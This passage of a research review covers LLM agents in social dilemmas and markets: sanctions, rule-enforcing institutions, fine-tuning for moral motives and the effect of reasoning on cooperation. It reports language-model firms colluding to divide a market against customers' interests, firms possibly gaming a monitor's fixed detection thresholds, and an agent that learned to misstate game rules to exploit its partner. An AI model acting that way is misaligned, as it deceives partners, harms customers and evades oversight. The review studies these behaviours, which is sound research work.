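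A fine can still make such an agent behave worse by changing its beliefs, even if its motives stay the same. Suppose a selfish agent could gain 6 tokens by free riding but suspects a 10 percent chance of exclusion from future rounds, which would lose it 100 tokens. The expected loss of 10 tokens exceeds the gain, so the agent contributes. If the authority then announces that the only penalty is a fine of 3 tokens, free riding brings a net gain of 3, and the agent starts to free ride. If the authority later cancels the fine, the gain rises to 6, and the agent continues to free ride, like the parents in Haifa who kept arriving late.

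Training can change an agent's motives. If a designer trains agents with a fine of 0.9 per withheld token in every round, an agent that always contributes earns the same reward as one that contributes only when it expects a fine. The designer therefore has no reason to expect training to produce the agent that always contributes, though it is more dependable. Which one emerges may depend on details of the learning process. Any concern an agent already had for others could also fade without affecting its reward, because the fine alone would keep it contributing.

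Leaving out the fine in some rounds would expose the difference but wouldn't necessarily create a lasting motive. An agent rewarded with its own payoff earns 0.6 more for each token it withholds in those rounds, so it would learn to contribute only when someone enforces the rule. To train a lasting motive, the designer would also have to reward contributing when no fine applies, for example by giving the agent credit for what the others gain. None of the simulations above tests whether sanctions crowd out concern that an agent acquired through training.

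### What persists without the sanction

A designer can test whether a rule has become an agent's own motive by removing the sanction and comparing contributions with their level before the sanction began. If contributions return to that level, the sanction was responsible for the improvement. If they stay higher, that is evidence that the agent has internalised the rule. If they fall lower, that suggests that the sanction weakened the agent's own motive (crowding out) or that the agent's beliefs changed.

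Judging a sanction's lasting effect requires a measurement before the sanction and a group that never faced it. Gneezy and Rustichini had both. Villatoro Segura's experiment with people began with ten rounds without punishment, but the matching simulation omitted them because the agents would have taken too long to recover. The simulation can therefore show that cooperation declined more slowly after punishment with messages than after punishment without them, but not whether either kind left agents more cooperative than they would have been with no punishment.

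The agents also have to know that the sanction has ended, and the test must last long enough for them to respond. An agent that learns from experience may keep contributing for a while because it hasn't yet learned that withholding is no longer punished. An agent that expects the sanction to return may contribute to protect its record. Running the test once with learning off and once with it on would separate the motive an agent has now from the one it would develop without enforcement.

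Agents that still contribute after all this may be attached to the rule or may care about the group. Lowering the multiplier from 1.6 to 0.8 would distinguish these motives, provided the agents know about the change. Agents attached to the rule would keep contributing even though this now left everyone worse off, while agents that cared about the group would stop.

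## Do enforced rules restrain agents built on language models?

A designer can write a rule into a language-model agent's prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. Software outside the agent can also monitor its actions and attach consequences to them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a simulated market where the designer wanted to prevent the agents from cooperating with each other at their customers' expense.

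### Two firms that can divide a market

Two agents each ran a firm that could sell two goods, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. One firm could make good A for 40 per unit and good B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. In every round, both firms chose how much of each good to make, up to 100 units in total. The researchers took this market from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each good was 100 minus half the quantity on sale.

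With these numbers, the firms earn more if each makes only its cheaper good and leaves the other good to its rival:

| | Firms compete independently | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper good | 46.7 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its costlier good | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The first column shows the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The second depends on both firms showing restraint, since either could earn another 200 by also selling 20 units of its rival's good.

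The agents couldn't send each other messages. They saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and they kept notes from one round to the next. Lin and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents could divide a market under these conditions without being told to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion and market division in the prompt, and an institution that could punish the firms. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three of the six pairings and different models in the other three.

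### How the institution works

The researchers describe the institution as a governance graph, which lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A public file sets out the whole graph before the first round, including the penalties and the evidence that triggers them.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice | Expires after a set time |
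| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 | Sustained improvement, or a credit for good behaviour |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A fifth status, Credited, applies briefly to a firm recovering from a fine. A firm earns a credit after two rounds of improvement and can use it to lower its fine by one level.

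Each round then proceeds in the same order:

1. Both firms receive a notice that gives their own status and their rival's, lists the behaviour under surveillance and explains how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. A detection program called the Oracle checks the public market records for four patterns. The firms may have changed output in the same direction at once, or kept their outputs unusually similar for several rounds. One firm may dominate a good, or a firm may concentrate on one good.
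4. If a pattern crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case, and the rules in the public file determine which change of status to request.
5. A second program, the Controller, confirms that the file allows the change, applies it and records it in a permanent log.
6. The market sets the prices, and the firms receive their profits.

Like the electronic institutions of the early 2000s, neither program uses a language model or needs access to the agents' inner workings. The institution does not change the quantities a firm chooses unless the firm is suspended.

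The fines are large compared with what the firms gain from collusion. At the lowest rate, a firm with a profit of 1,800 loses 630, while dividing the market adds 356 to its profit. The deterrence condition is therefore met if the firm expects to be fined at least 56 percent of the time.

### Severe collusion fell from half the runs to one in eighteen

The researchers scored each run on how much each firm specialised in a single good and how much a single firm dominated each good, compared with independent competition. They combined the two measures into a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reached tier 4 if, for instance, a firm's specialisation exceeded the independent level by more than 150 percent. The table covers 90 runs per condition.

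| | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mild signs only (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects. The tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Pairing different models did not reliably prevent collusion either.

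No run in any condition reached tier 0, and the institution intervened in 81 of its 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. The threat of penalties was therefore seldom enough to prevent behaviour that the institution flagged.

### Were the penalties responsible?

The ban was only an instruction, and it competed with an instruction to maximise profit in the same prompt. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained to be averse to collusion would behave. The ban included a warning that firms might be monitored, but nothing happened to firms that ignored the ban.

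The institution gave firms more information as well as penalties. Its notices included advice to diversify across goods and the number of clean rounds they still needed. A version that sent the same notices but never collected a fine would separate the effect of the advice from that of the punishment. The researchers had also tuned the institution in preliminary runs, while the ban was a single fixed text.

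Another difficulty is that the Oracle looked for specialisation and dominance, the same two things the tiers measure. A firm that learned to avoid penalties would therefore get a better score even if it had found another way to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds. For example, a firm could meet the concentration limit for recovery while keeping 77 percent of the sales of one good, compared with 64 percent under independent competition. The separate check on specialisation might or might not catch this.

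The tiers also don't measure harm to customers. The firms in Lin and colleagues' study often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If the two firms favor opposite goods, 85 units of each good go on sale at a price of 57.5, which is lower than under independent competition, but the run would still count as severe. Total profits were 16 percent lower with the institution than with no rules. This is consistent with a fall in collusion, but fines account for some of the difference.

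Real marketplaces also have more sellers, who can make contracts, hide information and enter or leave. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) criticise economic simulations with language models for generally using small, constrained settings. Automated sellers already meet outside the laboratory, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found pricing programs widespread on Amazon Marketplace. Those programs predate language-model agents, so the study can't show how such agents would respond to fines when real money is at stake.

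### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested mechanisms meant to create cooperation, whereas the market institution had to break it up. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the returns.

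Because the newer models almost always defected in the unmodified games, the researchers changed the games in several ways. With repetition, the same agents played each other again and could see the previous three rounds. They read in the prompt that each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another. With reputation, agents met new partners every round and could see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

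Under mediation, agents could let a program, the mediator, choose for them, and they knew its full plan in advance. In the four-agent public goods game, for example, the mediator might contribute everyone's tokens if all four agents delegate to it, but contribute none if any agent refuses. An agent that refuses then earns 10, instead of the 22 it would earn by free riding on three contributors. It earns 16 if it delegates along with the others, so a selfish agent has a reason to delegate.

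Contracts set payments between agents based on their actions. For both contracts and mediation, every agent proposed a design and the agents voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning contract or use the winning mediator.

The first two columns of results below show the share of choices that were cooperative. These shares can be calculated from the average payoffs because each act of cooperation in these two games adds the same amount to the total. The last two columns show average payoffs on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates).

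| Mechanism | Cooperation in public goods game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Payoff gain, all four games | Payoff gain after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 10% | 36% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 17% | 41% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 33% | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 47% | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 88% | 84% | 80% | 100% |

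Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among selfish agents if repeated play is likely enough to continue. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. Reputation did badly partly because a good record brought little benefit. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with a partner that had no record.

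Contracts require less skill from most agents because one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The software enforced every contract automatically, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments.

Agents could still earn very unequal payoffs under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1.0 that every agent gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. These averages varied widely across the three repetitions of each match, so they are weak evidence of which model negotiates better. But they show that a group can come close to full cooperation while leaving one member worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

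### Why selection favoured cooperation

The last column of the table shows payoffs after simulated users have switched to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the cooperative models. The mechanisms reverse this by reducing what agents earn from uncooperative choices.

With mediation, for example, GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the mediator, so it and its partners received the low payoffs of mutual defection. It gained only 24 percent on the scale above, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini gained at least 85 percent. As users abandoned GPT-4o, the remaining models more often met partners that also delegated, which further raised the payoff from delegating, and eventually the whole population cooperated.

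The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and the best response to others. The simulation changed only how common each model was and based the models' payoffs on games they had already played. It therefore can't show whether a model trained to earn more under these mechanisms would learn to cooperate or find a loophole.

### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

Agents in an open system may be able to avoid an institution. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents that choice in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, as in the four-agent game. Each agent received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. Before contributing, it joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Rewarding a member cost 1 token and gave that member 1, while punishing a member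 cost 1 token and took 3 from that member.

The prompt explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
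| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |

The first four models, which answer without an extended reasoning stage, each contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The stated reasoning from o1-mini was that it should contribute nothing because nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions. That reasoning is correct for an agent whose only goal is to maximize its own tokens, but no one had given o1-mini that goal.

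Agents running o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions but kept nearly half their tokens, so choosing sanctions did not guarantee high contributions. High contributions did not depend on punishment either, since GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone. The main comparison had no groups without the option of sanctions, so it can't show how much the institution raised contributions. Models inclined to contribute may simply also be inclined to join.

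Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and can undermine it. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without a reasoning stage also defected, which complicates that conclusion. But the prompts in the later study told the models to maximise their own points, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Electing a leader without power to punish

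*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which language-model agents share a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake. If they take too much, it collapses permanently. The agents can discuss how much each should take, but in the original version they had no formal way to govern themselves.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections and tested them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of up to six rounds, four candidates proposed policies for managing the resource and the other agents voted. The prompts gave each candidate a social attitude, from competitive to altruistic. The winner's policy guided the group, but every agent still decided privately how much to take.

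Across all three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted more than twice as long. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived | Runs that lasted all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
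| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |

Elected leaders did better on average than permanent leaders because voters usually rejected competitive candidates. But a permanent prosocial leader, who valued both its own harvest and the group's, did better than elected leaders. Elections are therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know the candidates' motives.

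These results don't isolate the effect of elections, because the groups with elections included four agents whose prompts gave them a social attitude, and the groups without leaders had none. Altruistic candidates took very little, which preserved the resource whether or not they won. Leaders also could not punish agents that ignored their policies, so the experiment is evidence about persuasion and guidance more than enforcement.

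### When agents write laws that bind them

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make rules that took effect automatically. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. Any agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program, that limited catches, imposed penalties, moved fish between accounts or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal before the agents voted, and any law that won a majority was binding in every later round.

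Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4, the 122B and Flash versions of Qwen 3.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and the 4.5 versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Developers have since released stronger models, which might write better laws or find more ways around them.

After each harvest, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 units could therefore supply 50 per round, more than the 35 that five agents needed. In the harshest version, the capacity shrank to 56, which could supply only 28 per round, enough for four agents. The table shows the share of each condition's 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

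| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough over the whole game | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement with plentiful fish is inconclusive. It would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for the six that Rehm made. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

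The agents proposed laws that would have reduced demand but rarely passed them. About 35 percent of proposed catch limits became law. When the preview on the ballot named an agent that the law would expel, only 1.6 percent passed. Many of these laws would have expelled several agents, often including the agent that proposed the law.

The wording of the ballot strongly affected the vote. Rehm asked the models to vote on versions of one expulsion law that differed in when the expulsion took effect. The law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named an agent that would leave immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview named no one. Most of the models voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked it. Whoever designs the ballot for such an institution therefore has considerable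 power over its laws, even without a vote.

Rehm also tried to improve the results in the harshest version. When one agent could pass laws alone, 15 percent of runs succeeded, which was not a significant improvement. Turning on extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised the rate by the same amount, although the agents still had to pass a law before distributing any of the reserve.

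Rehm's measure doesn't count expelling a member as starvation. The group lost members in all 11 successful runs with extended reasoning, but kept all five agents in 10 of the 11 successful runs with a reserve.

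## Can language models be given a concern for the group that lasts?

In a simulation, the designer can write concern for others into an agent's objective as a formula. A language model has no such formula to edit, so the concern has to come from its instructions or training.

The simplest method is to put an instruction or a persona (a description of the character the model should play) in the prompt. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower task, for example by rewarding moral choices or the group's payoff. A developer can also train a model on written values that apply to many kinds of situations, as Anthropic described in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026).

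| Source of the motive | What it changes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | Anyone who can edit the prompt or add to it |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output | Anyone who can fine-tune it again or return to the earlier version |
| Broad training on values | The parameters, with effects in many situations | The developer, and anyone else who can train the model further |

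A customer who can fine-tune a model to give it a moral motive can also try to replace that motive with a selfish one. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on the choices calculated for either a selfish player or a moral one.

A model that contributes to a group may be concerned for the group's welfare, following a habit, or obeying a description in its prompt. Making contributions useless, as in the test for attachment to a rule, can distinguish concern from habit. An obedient agent will change its behaviour when the description changes, even if the payoffs stay the same.

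### Personas that outweigh payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. Each agent chose between a green option and a harmful one, such as clean or polluting production. All four choosing the green option was a Nash equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and all four choosing the harmful option was one in the other 12. The researchers varied the description by running every scenario with and without personas, and with and without a full table of payoffs.

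Agents with personas almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see that it would benefit them. When agents had the table but no personas, Qwen-7B reached it in 65 percent of runs and Qwen-32B in 90 percent. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it in any condition.

The Qwen models seem to have been following the persona descriptions, since the payoffs were the same with and without them. But the models didn't follow payoffs well without personas either. In the 41 green scenarios, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 96 percent of runs with neither personas nor the payoff table, but in only 17 percent with the table alone. The prompts without personas told agents to act strategically, which the models may have taken as a cue to play a selfish character. The table also listed 16 combinations of actions, perhaps too many for models of this size to work through.

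Small changes in the wording of the personas also affected the results. Across seven versions, each scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average.

A moral description doesn't always work, however. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models often failed to act on an explicit moral context when doing so would have lowered their payoffs. The written ban on collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market had a similar weakness.

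### Fine-tuning with moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used training to instill the motive instead. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 4 while its partner earned 0. The prompt gave both players' previous moves and labelled the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't simply recall what it had read about the game.

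The researchers compared a selfish reward, which was the agent's own payoff, with two moral ones:

duty-based reward = −3 if the agent defects after its partner cooperated, otherwise 0

welfare-based reward = own payoff + partner's payoff

They also tested a combined reward, which added the duty-based penalty to the agent's own payoff. The table shows what each action earns if the partner repeats its previous move.

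| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Duty-based | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare-based | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Combined | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The welfare-based reward favours cooperation whatever the partner does, so defectors can exploit the agent. The combined reward favours cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

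In the main experiment, the model trained against a partner that copied the model's previous move. With the selfish reward, it learned to defect. With the duty-based reward, it almost never defected after the partner had cooperated, and with the welfare-based reward, it learned to cooperate. The model was prompted throughout to get the highest possible score, so training with the duty-based and welfare-based rewards overrode an instruction to be selfish.

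Fine-tuning could also reverse an earlier motive. Models trained on the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral one for the second half behaved much like those trained only on the moral reward. Tennant and colleagues didn't test the opposite order, which would show how easily someone could remove a moral motive.

They then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The duty-based models almost always kept to their rule, and they defected mostly after the partner had defected. The welfare-based models almost always cooperated, even in a game where the highest total required defecting. An agent that cared about the total would have defected there, so these models had probably learned a habit of cooperating.

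Other tests also suggest that the models had learned a habit. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the models couldn't adjust. When the same labels appeared in unrelated requests with no payoffs, the models tended to choose as they had in the game. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that even the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that a moral principle had carried over. It proposes training the reasoning behind a choice as well as the choice.

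### Training for selfish partners

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when cooperative models meet selfish ones. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the hands determine which agent values a coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If both always claim every coin, each averages 27.5 per round. If the coins always go to the agent that values them more, each averages 50.

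Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own payoff led to greedy play in all three games tested and in every model family, including models that had cooperated at first. Training on the sum of both payoffs produced almost perfect cooperation, but greedy agents could exploit it. The researchers therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out for an agent than usual. In simplified form, the method reinforces an action according to

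own advantage + weight × own recent advantages × partner's advantage

If the agent has recently done well, the added term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner. The agent therefore learns to return favours and to retaliate. These are the average payoffs for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training | With the same kind of agent | With a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
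|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed partner. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to take most of the gains, sometimes by misstating which hand beat which. The one trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most.

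This gives better protection than the welfare-based reward, but it isn't a concern for welfare. Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 when paired with partners trained on the sum of payoffs, while those partners earned 37.1. The agents had learned to help partners who might retaliate and to take more from those who didn't.

The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed. Every game in these experiments had only two players, which makes retaliation simple. In the four-agent public goods game, by contrast, an agent that withholds its tokens to punish one free rider also hurts the other contributors.

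Training against varied partners may make some of this machinery unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, without building in assumptions about how partners learn. The agents learned to adapt to each partner during play, which made them vulnerable to extortion. Because each side could extort the other, they learned to cooperate.

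### Does generosity survive reasoning?

Some models are generous without any special fine-tuning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models choose once whether to contribute 100 points to a pot that was doubled and split equally among four players. An agent that contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 in total, so contributing is worthwhile for an agent with any prosocial weight above one third.

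GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58 percent. Most other models also contributed less with reasoning:

| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
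| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning also made OpenAI's models less willing to give up points to punish someone who had harmed a third party. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. This effect varied between model families. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o over ten rounds by free riding. But all-o1 groups averaged only 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

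Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models tend to give, while reasoning methods carry over a competitive approach from research on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative. A simpler explanation is that the prompt gave the models no goal, and reasoning led them to treat maximising their own points as the goal. In one trial, GPT-4o planned its own reasoning steps, and the last step included ensuring its self-interest.

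The request to reflect may also have implied that the first answer was wrong. o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning, although the experiment with written steps avoids this problem by using GPT-4o throughout. Claude's results show that reasoning doesn't always remove generosity. Where it does remove it, the original giving was probably a habit, because the same calculation would have given an agent that valued the others' gains a reason to contribute.

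Later stages of training may also weaken cooperation in long games. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven families of small open models after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds. In a public goods game with a return of 0.4 per token, the same return as in the four-agent game, cooperation averaged 57 percent after the first stage, 34 percent after the second and 31 percent after the third when agents could see the last 40 rounds.

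Showing agents the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1, 8 and 11 percentage points at the three stages, averaged over six games. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that this effect varies widely between models. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time.

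Later training didn't necessarily remove a concern for others. The models at the first stage hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, so some of their cooperation may have been close to random choice. The prompts also asked for a high long-run payoff, and later training may have made the models better at pursuing it.

### Contributing when it helps nobody

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether agents contribute out of habit by making contributions useless. Six agents started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total was below 120, a catastrophe might destroy whatever the agents had kept. The pool returned nothing, so contributing could only help prevent the catastrophe.

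If the risk of catastrophe is below 50 percent, the group does best on average by contributing nothing. Above 50 percent, it does best by contributing exactly 120, or 20 each. If there is no risk, a contribution is lost, and neither self-interest nor concern for others justifies it.

The table shows average contributions per agent in groups of identical models. The ordinary prompt said that the group "must" reach the target. A neutral version removed this kind of language, and another version added that only the agent's own final cash mattered.

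| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, neutral prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

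Under the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk and contributing helped nobody. Most gave close to an equal share of the target, which suggests a habit of contributing an equal share. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing when there was no risk, but it contributed about 20 at every other level of risk unless the prompt stated a selfish goal.

Stating that goal stopped most of the useless contributions. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a goal of maximising the group's payoff, so it isn't clear whether the models needed a selfish goal or just a definite one. When asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk tested, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Extreme caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk, though it might explain contributing when the risk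 is small.

Habits that work among identical agents can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always contributed exactly enough to reach the target. Qwen agents often contributed nothing in the last round, so groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

### New partners and unfamiliar settings

The Concordia contest tested cooperation in richer situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 25 teams. The teams' agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub to visit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and competed in a reality show.

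Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In some tests, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent. In others, the submitted agent joined a group of agents with a different strategy, such as unconditional generosity or stubbornness.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuading others, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their designs to those scenarios.

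This is weak evidence about trained motives. All the agents used Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters that is now well behind the best, and teams could change only the code and prompts around it. The scores also depend on skill, since an agent may try to make a strike succeed but fail to persuade its co-workers to join. The contest does show that a prompt that works with familiar partners may not work with new ones, and that a motive to cooperate doesn't always lead to successful cooperation.

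### Do cooperative agents survive competition?

If users can choose their agents' motives, they may abandon the cooperative ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. The prompt asked for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. The same model then turned each strategy into a program, so the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

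The models responded to the description. In the public goods game, Claude's programs cooperated 68 percent of the time with a collective prompt and 8 percent with a selfish one, averaged over every possible sequence of the other players' moves. But the collective programs didn't always serve the group. In a game that needed only half the players to contribute, GPT's collective programs contributed 91 percent of the time, and the extra contributions were wasted.

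The researchers then simulated 512 users who could see how much others earned and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who did better. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the lowest possible total to 100 percent for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
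|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold for avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

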